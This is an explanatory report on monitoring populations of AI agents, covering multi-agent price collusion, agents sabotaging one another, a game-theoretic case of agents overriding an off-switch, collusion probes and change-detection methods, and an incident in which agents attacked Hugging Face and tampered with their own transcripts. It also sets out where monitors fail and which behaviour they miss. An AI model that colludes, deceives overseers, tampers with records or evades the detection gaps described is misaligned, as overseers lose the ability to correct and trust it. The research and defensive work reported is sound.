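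Identical choices of name do little harm, but other shared behavior can be more harmful. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Sending frequent requests is sensible for an agent that has the queue to itself, but it jams the queue when every agent does it. The habit may well have come from the shared model, but only a group of agents could cause the jam. An overseer who tested one agent with an empty queue would have seen its job go through and missed the problem.

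Anthropic also placed between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. The agents all had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

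An overseer who could read the private channel would have found an explicit agreement in the first version but none in the second, as with the German petrol stations. Equal prices alone are ambiguous, because competition can also drive identical sellers to the same price, close to cost. A price that stays high is a stronger sign of collusion. An experimenter could test whether the sellers were responding to each other or merely reasoning alike by changing one listed price and seeing whether the rest follow.

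In the fourth experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting orders. Each had to translate the same shared program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested. With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's programs and passed off their own code as another agent's. No one had told the agents to fight, and any of the three orders would have been harmless on its own.

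The endings depended on the model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. Episodes with the Mythos models and Opus 4.8 mostly settled within two hours, so overseers as slow as the online shop's would often have arrived after the fight was over.

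A truce was also not always what the owners wanted. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest for the fastest version of the program. The agent programming in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losers then gave up the task their users had set. The three agents had decided ownership by a procedure that no person had approved. In other successful truces, the agents cleaned up their damage and asked a human to decide, which is better for oversight, though both kinds count as peaceful.

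### Why safety does not compose

A property composes if a group has it whenever every member does. Some safety properties compose, such as being unable to reach the internet. If no agent can reach it, neither can the group. Anderson argues that many other safety properties don't compose.

In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude to divide the work into tasks that looked harmless and hand them to subagents. None of the subagents saw the whole plan, and a rule that an agent must refuse harmful work protects only against harm the agent can recognise.

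Because the hackers set out to defeat the safeguards, their case may reveal little about ordinary groups. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied groups without such an adversary. They built an AI consultancy, whose managers, specialists and interns exchange emails, and an AI software team, and compared each with a single agent running the same model. Ten consultancy tasks drew on cases in which US federal agencies had punished companies. The two software tasks involved trade-offs between gaining views and limiting misinformation in a news service, and between reducing costs and catching sepsis cases in a hospital.

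With the older model Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics, on average, than the single agents. The ethics score for the consultancy measured how well a proposal followed the published principles on which Anthropic trains Claude. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. The single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers because it judged this predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The organisation suggested finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

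Shen and colleagues found that refusals, which earn full marks for ethics, explained only about 22% of the single agents' advantage over organisations. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found those from organisations less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for those from single agents.

The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow parts, and agents that handled only web searches or financial projections did not consider the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents with broader roles raised objections, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. On the software team, one agent proposed a design that maximised misinformation. The agent that reviewed it had a more balanced design of its own, but deferred to the first agent and approved the proposal.

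The result does not hold for every model. With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.14, because single agents and organisations improved by the same amount. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models, one of which had low ethics scores even when it worked alone. Developers can apparently remove the gap through training in some tasks, but they can't assume that better behaviour in single agents will carry over to a team.

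Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction between models can magnify their individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size. A test of ten agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a hundred will behave. *More is different when AI agents work together, study suggests*, from City St George's, cautions that the bias studied is a mismatch between individual and group choices in a minimal coordination task, rather than a departure from human values.

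### How agents that accept correction can form a group that does not

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents can fail to be corrigible. The proof extends an earlier model in which a single agent can act at once, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The human knows the value of acting, but the agent does not. Waiting lets the human block a harmful action, but the human sometimes makes mistakes.

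Suppose the agent's belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that β measures how error-prone the human is. The agent then prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

It defers when its uncertainty about the action is large enough relative to how good or bad it expects the action to be. When σ and β both equal 1, it defers if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

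In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one manager can switch either off. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the campaigns run alone. Acting means launching a campaign in a way that overrides the manager's switch. The table gives the payoff each agent expects, with agent 1's first.

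| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so both are corrigible alone. But if both are waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41 instead of 0.39). Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both acting is the only combination of choices in which neither agent would gain by switching alone, but both expect less from it than from both waiting.

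Agent 1 acts because waiting would also let the manager run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 thinks would be harmful. If agent 2 is going to launch, agent 1's decision changes the result by (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this difference to be about 0.38, with a variance of 0.32, so the formula's limit for deferring falls from 0.5 to 0.16. Agent 1 is almost as optimistic as before but much less uncertain, so it has less to gain from asking.

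If the joint value were u₁ + u₂, the difference would be u₁, the same as when agent 1 is alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility always composes when values add up this way. A small departure from this sum can stop it from composing. For example, if running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign will value it at 0.55 when the other campaign launches, which is over the limit.

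The formula implies that agents can be affected even when they aren't on the edge of disobedience, although the margins in the table are narrow. If each agent's optimism about its own campaign equals its pessimism about the other's, acting together is a stable outcome whenever both exceed 0.3, well below the individual limit of 0.5. The model leaves out a good deal, though. Its agents choose simultaneously, can't talk to each other and can override the switch. Communication might let them agree to wait, and a switch they can't override would remove the problem, at least for as long as it works.

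### When a group counts as an agent

The philosopher Christian List has argued that some groups, such as companies and states, are agents in their own right. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, List says that an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment in pursuit of those goals. Emergent properties are therefore not enough to make a group an agent. A crowd flowing through a public space may have them, but it does not meet List's conditions because nothing in the crowd as a whole represents a goal.

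The conditions are easy to meet and do not require consciousness. According to *Beyond Personhood* (2024), List and the philosopher Philip Pettit use a simple robot as a standard example of an agent. In their view, as summarised in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), members of a group agent need not share its beliefs or desires.

None of the conditions sets a minimum lifetime. A group of AI agents could apparently meet them for just an hour, if its picture of the world and its goal last long enough to guide what it does. The eighteen agents that chose the same branch name do not qualify, because their choices served no common goal. The price-fixing agents with a private channel come much closer to qualifying. By the third round, they had a view of the market, an agreed minimum price and the means to enforce or adjust it. It is less clear whether the goal belonged to the group,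 since each agent was already pursuing high profits for itself.

The programming contest is a better candidate. The three agents set up a procedure, and its result led two of them to abandon their original goals, so adding up what the agents wanted at the start doesn't explain the outcome. But the group may have had only one decision to make, and a group that dissolves after one decision is at best a borderline case. The evidence would be stronger if the group kept pursuing its aim when circumstances changed, or if other members took over when one dropped out.

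Whether a pattern belongs to the group or to its members matters to an overseer mainly for choosing what to act on. Anderson notes that the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face fits two descriptions. Either contact with the others made each agent worse, or the group was itself an agent with worse aims than its members. If the first is right, isolating the agents may be enough to improve them. If the second is right, the overseer has to find whatever carries the group's goal, such as a shared file or an agreement, because new members could pick up the goal from it.

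Responsibility is harder to assign. List points out that when no employee is to blame for a harm, the law can still hold the company liable and make it pay. This works because a company has assets and still exists when the case comes to court. A group of AI agents that lasts two hours has no assets and will be gone by then, so any compensation would have to come from the people or companies that ran the agents.

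## Detecting a pattern that nobody has specified in advance

The online shop's overseers noticed their agents' trick because a program happened to count customers who wrote in a second time. If the agents had instead learned to settle complaints with unnecessary refunds, those customers would not have written again and the count would not have changed. Overseers can't list everything a population of agents might do, so some of their monitors have to detect patterns that nobody has described yet.

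### Known patterns, departures from normal and unknown structure

An overseer who already knows about early closures can write a program that counts complaints closed before the customer replies, but that program will miss every other trick. The shop's real alarm compared the number of repeat complaints with the usual number. It could therefore go off without any information about the cause, but it needed a record of what was usual. On the shop's first day, no such record would exist, and the overseer could only look for structure. For instance, software could sort the closed complaints into groups of similar ones, and the overseer might notice that no customer in one large group had replied. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a tool for this work, Docent, which searches, clusters and summarises agents' records. Such software will nearly always find some groups,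 though, and most will be harmless, like a group of complaints about kettles.

Detection gets worse as the overseer's prior knowledge shrinks. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) trained and tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 agent actions, about a fifth of them wrong. The agents worked in teams through escape rooms, which are chains of puzzles in which every action has a known right answer. The benchmark scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong action as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

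| Information available to the method | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Labels for all the training actions | 0.88 |
| Labels for 5% of the wrong actions | 0.80 |
| Examples of correct actions only | 0.70 |
| No labels | 0.60 |

The best method without labels was Gemma 4, one of Google's open models, which judged the actions without having seen any examples. A stronger model might do better, but puzzle errors are easier to detect than many patterns in a population because each one belongs to a single action. The methods averaged 0.51 when agents chose the wrong order for the puzzles, which is a mistake only in relation to later steps.

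### When normal keeps changing

Agents in a population learn, take on new tasks and receive new models, so last month's record may be a poor guide to what is normal today. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studies this problem with a tool from factory quality control. A control chart calculates the average and standard deviation of a measurement over a reference period, then raises an alarm when a new reading is too far from the average, often more than three standard deviations.

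The population had five agents that asked one another questions and stored the replies. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers, while the answers to the other ten changed occasionally. Agents that kept updating their memory stayed fairly accurate, whereas agents that stuck to the first answer they heard fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions. The population's owner would therefore want the agents to keep learning, but a chart with a fixed reference period raised repeated false alarms as they did.

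A chart that used the most recent 200 rounds as its reference avoided most of these alarms. But a moving reference gradually absorbs any lasting change, so a slow shift may never be detected, even by methods that add up evidence over time. Even a sudden change stands out only until it fills the reference window, and then the chart treats it as normal. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every harmful drift.

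A normal level is easier to define for behavior that should never happen. OpenAI meant the agents in its ExploitGym tests to work alone, so the normal number of messages between them was zero, however much the agents learned. A fixed reference would have been right for that measurement.

### The trade-off between speed and false alarms

Even when normal behavior is stable, an overseer has to choose between fast alarms and reliable ones. Suppose early closures normally make up 1% of a population's actions and suddenly rise to 3%. A single early closure doesn't show that the rate has changed, so the overseer has to collect evidence until chance is no longer a plausible explanation, and that takes time.

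The standard procedure is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score. For each new action x, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely x is under the new behaviour, p₁, than under the old, p₀:

new score = max(0, old score + ln(p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

An early closure adds ln(0.03/0.01), or about 1.10, and any other action subtracts about 0.02. The score can't go below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up a deficit that would hide a later change. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold, h.

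While nothing has changed, the score tends to fall. After the change it rises, by an average per action of

D = 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new behaviour differs from the old. At this rate, the score takes about h/D actions to reach the threshold.

A low threshold gives a fast alarm, but an unlucky run of early closures can reach it when nothing has changed. To see how often, count from any given action and multiply the likelihood ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) together. If nothing has changed, the product has an average of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches e^h is at most 1/e^h. It follows that false alarms are at least e^h actions apart on average, a bound that *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states together with the one for the delay. An overseer who wants at least γ actions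 between false alarms can therefore set h to ln(γ), and the delay is approximately

ln(γ)/D.

*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that no procedure can do better in the worst case under the same limit on false alarms.

Suppose the population produces 10 actions a second and the overseer accepts one false alarm per 100,000 seconds, a little over a day. Then γ is one million actions and ln(γ) is 13.8. The delay is 13.8/0.0132, or about 1,050 actions, which take 105 seconds. About 31 early closures occur in that time, compared with the normal 10 or 11.

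Now suppose the overseer can read only a random 1% of the actions, which is one every ten seconds. The same limit on false alarms now allows one per 10,000 readings, so ln(γ) falls to 9.2. The average delay is about 700 readings, which take 1.9 hours. A pattern that lasts 27 minutes, as in the periodic reviewer example, would be over long before then. Reading 5% of the actions would cut the average delay to about 27 minutes, just as the pattern ends, and reading 10% would cut it to just under 15.

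For an overseer who reads everything, making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only 17 seconds. Faint changes delay it much more, since a rise from 1% to 2% takes almost six minutes to detect.

All these figures assume that the overseer knows which event to count and how common it will become. A score tuned to a rise to 3% falls on average if the real rise is to 1.5%, so an alarm would come only by chance. The usual remedy is to run many scores at once, each tuned to a different change. *A Quantum Speedup in Localizing Transmission Loss Change in Optical Networks* (2025), an analysis of faults in optical networks, sets the threshold for E possible changes at ln((E+1)γ). For a thousand equally detectable changes, this lengthens the delay from 105 seconds to 157. A long list of candidates therefore adds relatively little delay, but a pattern unlike any on the list may never raise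 an alarm.

The formula also assumes that actions are independent, but the actions of agents that share a model or copy each other are not. Thirteen early closures in a row reach the threshold, so if thirteen copies of one model all respond to a single odd message with an early closure, the alarm can go off within two seconds even though nothing lasting has changed. An overseer of such a population needs a higher threshold than the formula gives and has to accept the extra delay.

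### Warning signs before a change

CUSUM can only respond after a change has begun. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is about to change, mainly slower recovery from small disturbances and rising variance. Both follow from a simple model. Let x be how far some measurement, such as the share of agents using a shortcut, lies from its usual level, and suppose that each minute

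x(next) = φ·x(now) + noise.

Here φ is the part of a disturbance that remains after a minute. If φ is 0.5, half of any disturbance disappears every minute. If the forces that restore the usual level weaken and φ rises to 0.9, a disturbance takes more than six minutes to halve. New disturbances then add to what remains of old ones, so x varies more. Its variance is the variance of the noise divided by 1 − φ², so the rise in φ from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it about four times as large. When φ reaches 1, the measurement no longer returns to its usual level.

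For AI agents, the case for these signs is mainly mathematical, and measuring them takes time. When φ is 0.9, successive readings are so similar that 500 of them estimate the variance only to within about 20%. At one reading a minute, collecting them takes more than eight hours, so the method suits populations that lose stability over days. An overseer could learn about recovery sooner by causing a small disturbance, for example by correcting a few agents and timing how quickly the old habit returns. Variance can also rise for harmless reasons, such as a more varied set of tasks.

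The signs do not help when a change comes without a gradual loss of stability. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, spread quickly to most of the agents on the message board after one of them found a way to obtain private files. Even hours of careful measurement beforehand might not have shown anything unusual in how the population recovered from disturbances.

### Comparing agents' answers over time

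A population of agents can change in ways that no count of a single kind of event captures. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025) describes a method for asking agents the same questions at different times and measuring how much their answers change. The method requires no access to the agents' internal workings.

Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress, using each member's real Twitter posts up to a given date. At 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, every agent answered each of 100 public health questions 25 times. Software turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and a statistical method placed all the agents on one map, with agents that gave similar answers close together. To test whether an agent had really moved between two dates, they shuffled its answers between the dates many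 times and compared the actual movement with those the shuffling produced.

The largest shifts in the answers about health clustered around the first two years of Covid-19. The correlation between the size of a shift and its closeness to the middle of that period was 0.51, where 1 is perfect. The correlation was 0.01 for 100 questions about sweets and chocolate, and 0.34 for general politics, though the 0.34 could be chance. In simulations, the test raised false alarms for 5–10% of agents that had not changed; the intended rate was 5%.

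The researchers did not need to predict what the agents would start saying about health, but they chose health as a topic because they knew about the pandemic. An overseer who had asked only about chocolate would have missed the shift. The method is also slow. Collecting the answers for one topic and one date took about three hours on a high-end graphics processor, though more processors or fewer questions would shorten this. Because the method relies on agents' answers, it could miss a change in what they do, such as closing complaints early.

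### New clusters in the interaction graph

An overseer who can't tell what agents are discussing may still notice who has started talking to whom. An interaction graph represents agents as points and the messages or other influence between them as lines. A new, tightly connected cluster in the graph may be a team that nobody set up.

An overseer with no suspects has to consider a vast number of possible clusters. Suppose each pair in a population of 100 agents has a 2% chance of exchanging messages in any hour. Eight agents make 28 pairs, so a group of eight will normally have no links or just one. If the overseer already suspects eight particular agents, four links among them are strong evidence, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in 450 hours. But there are about 186 billion ways to pick eight agents out of 100, and some of those groups will be well connected by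 luck. To keep these chance clusters to fewer than one every 50 hours, the overseer has to ignore any group with fewer than 12 links.

*SentinelAgent* (2025) applies the idea of a live graph to AI agents, with points for both agents and tools. A language model updates the graph, looks for unusual points and lines, and can raise an alarm or intervene. The developers tested the system in two case studies, which can show that it runs but give little evidence of how often it would find a new cluster. Ma and colleagues offer broader evidence on graph methods, but for finding faulty actions rather than clusters. One graph method scored 0.83 when it had labels. Of two trained only on correct examples, one scored 0.70 and the other 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

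A graph also shows only the channels that the overseer records. OpenAI's test agents communicated through a store of software packages, so a graph of approved message channels would have shown hundreds of agents with no links between them. If the graph had included reads and writes in the store, even a few links would have been a reason to investigate.

### Choosing what to inspect

The CUSUM example assumed that an overseer who can read only a few actions picks them at random. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) test a more selective approach in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*. Before an agent's action takes effect, their system checks it against rules that take little compute to apply. A rule may cover a single action, such as a particular kind of command, or a sequence, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule applies, an AI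 model inspects the action together with the agent's recent history, and can block the action.

The same model also writes the rules and revises them after examining missed attacks and false alarms. It keeps a revision only if this improves

J = detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (inspection cost/original cost).

The researchers compared three arrangements on 149 recorded runs of agents doing office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

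| Arrangement | Inspections per run | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every action | 8.15 | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Original rules | 6.64 | 37.0% | 13.2% |
| Revised rules | 2.33 | 72.8% | 5.9% |

With the revised rules, the model inspected about 29% as many actions as under full inspection and caught 59 unsafe runs instead of 66. If only one action in each run had revealed the danger, inspecting a random 29% of actions would have caught about 19 of those 66. The false-alarm rate is less certain, because the revised rules flagged 24% of 33 safe runs in an earlier check.

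The savings come from looking where trouble has appeared before, so the method is less useful against new kinds of trouble. Full inspection caught ten unsafe runs that the revised rules missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action, such as a software upgrade or a click in a browser. An overseer could guard against this by also inspecting a small random sample. Such a sample could reveal any pattern, though it would be slow to reveal a new one, as the CUSUM figures show.

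### Reading models' internal activity

Agents that collude may write nothing suspicious. But developers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to find signs of deception in a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it writes. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) extends this technique from single models to groups. Riedl's synergy test also checks for coordination in a group, but it uses the agents' behaviour and needs hundreds of games.

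The training data came from committees of four agents that voted on questions in medicine, finance and other fields. In some runs, a few members had a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push through a particular result. The probe gave every agent a score, and the researchers combined the scores in several ways, such as taking the highest or comparing the top two with the bottom two. They then tested the probe on new situations without retraining it.

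It separated colluding from honest committees perfectly. It also did very well on a card game in which one player signalled the count to another through ordinary table talk, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for the best method on each of four models. It did worse on tasks with a different structure, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price. When Rose and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of honest groups raised an alarm, their best method caught 38% of the colluding groups on these tasks. At those rates, an overseer who checked 1,000 groups a day, one of them colluding, would get about ten false alarms a day and one real detection every two or three days.

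The most important unspecified pattern to detect is collusion that nobody has ordered. In one task, pairs of agents approved each other's work without being able to check it. The best of five detection methods scored 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. The agents stated their reasons for colluding in only 2 of 229 cases, so a monitor that read their messages would also have struggled. Rose and colleagues add that some of these agents may have used poor judgement rather than colluded.

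Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a likely reason for the weak transfer. In the original tests, every colluder had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. A probe trained in the original way could not tell these refusers from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the instruction was removed from the model's input.

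Detection had also looked easier than it was because it was measured after the committee had voted. At that point, a rule that only checks whether anyone chose the colluders' option scores 0.990. Before the vote, when an overseer could still prevent the harm, the same rule detects nothing. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the option by then.

Activations seem to carry some information about an agent's decision. When Mohsin and Rahman let agents choose whether to collude and trained a probe on their choices, the probe still scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. It caught 45% of attempts before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also trained some models to have the goal of colluding, without any instruction, and their probes identified these agents almost perfectly. But a goal that developers have trained in may leave a stronger trace than one that emerges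 among agents. Nobody told the agents at OpenAI to attack Hugging Face together, so a probe that responds mainly to instructions would have had little to detect. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which an overseer who rents a model from another company will usually lack.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

An alarm may show that a group of agents has failed without showing where the failure began. Researchers call the search for this origin "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as an agent's action that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success, and counts the earliest decisive error as the cause.

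Three experts applied this definition to 184 failures from 127 systems of agents. The work took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The researchers then had language models do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step was right in 14.2%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

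The later tests by Ma and colleagues suggest why the task is hard. When one error led to others, detection methods were slightly worse at finding the first error than at finding similar isolated errors, but better at finding errors in the middle of the chain, by up to 12 percentage points for methods trained on labels. An alarm is therefore likely to direct an overseer to a consequence before its cause. Tracing the cause from the records may also be difficult. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when agents plan together, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning.

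Some emergent patterns have no decisive error. If two of the shop's agents had separately added the early-closing tip to the notes, correcting either one would have left the other tip in place, and the trick would still have spread. Attribution by this definition would identify neither agent, although both tips and the scoring rule helped cause the pattern. In such a case, the overseer has to describe how the pattern arises and persists, which takes more than naming an agent and a step.

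## Naming and describing new patterns

When the online shop's alarm went off, the staff could not have told a colleague what to look for until an employee worked out that the agents were closing complaints before customers had replied.

### What a name is for

"Early closure" would be a good name for this trick. With it, the staff can count complaints about kettles, refunds and late parcels as cases of the same thing. The head of support can accept the employee's judgement without rereading the 25 complaints. The shop can also write a rule against early closures, which it could not do while it knew only that something was wrong.

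A name can imply more than the evidence supports. If the employee had called the trick "fraud", colleagues would have assumed that the agents meant to cheat customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* addresses this by stating that words such as "colluding" refer only to a pattern of behaviour and its effects, not to human-like intent. An overseer who uses the word this way doesn't have to work out what agents intended before stopping them from fixing prices.

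### What makes a name good

A good name helps readers predict something beyond its definition. For example, if a complaint is an "early closure", the customer will probably write again. The name "complaints closed on a Tuesday" is just as precise, but it doesn't help readers predict anything of interest.

The prediction also has to stay true long enough to be useful. If it holds for V hours after the pattern starts, and overseers need D hours to find the name, they have V − D hours left to use it. In the shop, D was almost two and a half hours. If the agents had switched to another trick at noon, the name would have been useful for half an hour.

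Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, provide data on how well named patterns predict failure. They studied debates in which several AI models discuss a question over several rounds before giving a joint answer. They built a set of labels for what had gone wrong in 3,211 failed debates, then used a model that did not know the outcomes to apply those labels to 500 successful debates. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that half of all debates fail, which is close to the actual rate.

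| Label | Share of failed debates | Share of successful debates | Chance that a debate with this label failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 60% | 8% | 88% |
| Premature consensus | 71% | 20% | 78% |
| Any reasoning error | 35% | 35% | 50% |

Knowing that a debate contained a reasoning error doesn't help predict how it ended. "Persistent wrong framing" is a far better predictor, though partly because a group that keeps misunderstanding the question is already close to a wrong answer. Predicting an error before it happens is harder. When Pitre and colleagues trained a program to warn of premature consensus one round ahead, it caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were right.

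### How METR and Redwood described the Hugging Face incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much work it can take to describe a population. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. Their description changed as they received more records.

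| Visit in 2026 | Records | State of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more. The full message board arrived late on the last day. | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 transcripts, which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity | Basic types of message identified, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, which covered over 90% of the activity on the main board | Messages sorted by project, and tampering with transcripts discovered |

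The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents searched all the transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. For every relevant entry, they wrote an explanation, chose a subcategory and rated the entry's importance from 1 to 5.

The results of such a search depend on the category it starts from. An early search for deception missed the agents' tampering with their own transcripts, which was found only in follow-up work. The investigators then added a search for tampering, but it also missed some cases, including tampering by the agent that had started the main board.

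To sort the messages by project, an analysis agent turned the investigators' rough notes into a list of 56 subcategories, and another model assigned messages to them. The investigators later grouped the subcategories into broader categories. The model could not reliably distinguish attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with transcripts, so the investigators merged the two, which made the description less detailed but more reliable.

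Definitions also affected the estimates. A strict classifier found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates of about 50% used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with scoring. An overseer comparing these figures might mistake the change in definition for a change in the agents.

METR says the analysis agents were often unreliable. They wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand. They believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided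 most of the errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

### Reading the agents' own words

The investigators also misread the word "PHASEONE", which appeared often in the agents' messages and reasoning. At first they took it for a phase of a large project, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name. The agent that started the main board had called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, and a later agent with the same task took a similar name and continued the first agent's work.

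The mistake could have badly misled an overseer, though it was understandable because the agents did talk about phases, teams and deadlines. An overseer who took PHASEONE for a project phase might expect a second phase to follow, but the later PHASEONE was a coordinator that someone could have switched off. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it.

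The agents also developed a shared vocabulary for coordinating their work.

| Word | Meaning on the board |
|---|---|
| HOLD | A request to leave a shared resource alone or to delay an action |
| VETO | An objection meant to stop an action that another agent has announced |
| Owner | The agent in charge of a resource or project |
| Poisoned | Having already seen a task's answer by a forbidden route |
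| RESETWATCH | Reports about unexpected restarts of the agents' computing environments |

When agents mentioned a veto, it did not always mean that others had a real chance to object. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent checked how long its colleagues had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file only after no one vetoed the plan. The owner later thanked the agent. In another case, an agent proposed a riskier action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. An overseer who took every mention of a veto as evidence of a working approval system would have overestimated how well the agents coordinated.

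Searching for one word can also miss the same practice under another name. On 9 July, an agent created a "mailbox" where others could leave it messages, but no one used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently and called it an "inbox", and this version spread. A search for "mailbox" alone would have missed the inbox.

### Fixed lists and discovered categories

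An overseer can sort records into an existing list of categories, or let software group the records and then name the groups. A fixed list lets the overseer compare months or companies, but it may have no category for a new pattern. Pitre and colleagues combined the two methods. They chose six broad categories in advance, and AI models proposed narrower labels within them. The models also clustered cases that didn't fit the list, to see whether it needed a new label.

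These labels worked fairly well. Three people read each of 200 failed debates and described what had gone wrong before they saw the list, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of the narrow labels. The researchers did this matching themselves, so they may have been generous. Compared with the final human labels, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1. F1 penalises both missing and wrong labels. The agents at OpenAI worked through files, memory and tools, and Pitre and colleagues caution that such agents may fail in ways their list does not cover.

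Human labels are also imperfect. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reduced a published list of 14 failure types to four, but three trained annotators still agreed only moderately on the main category, scoring 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

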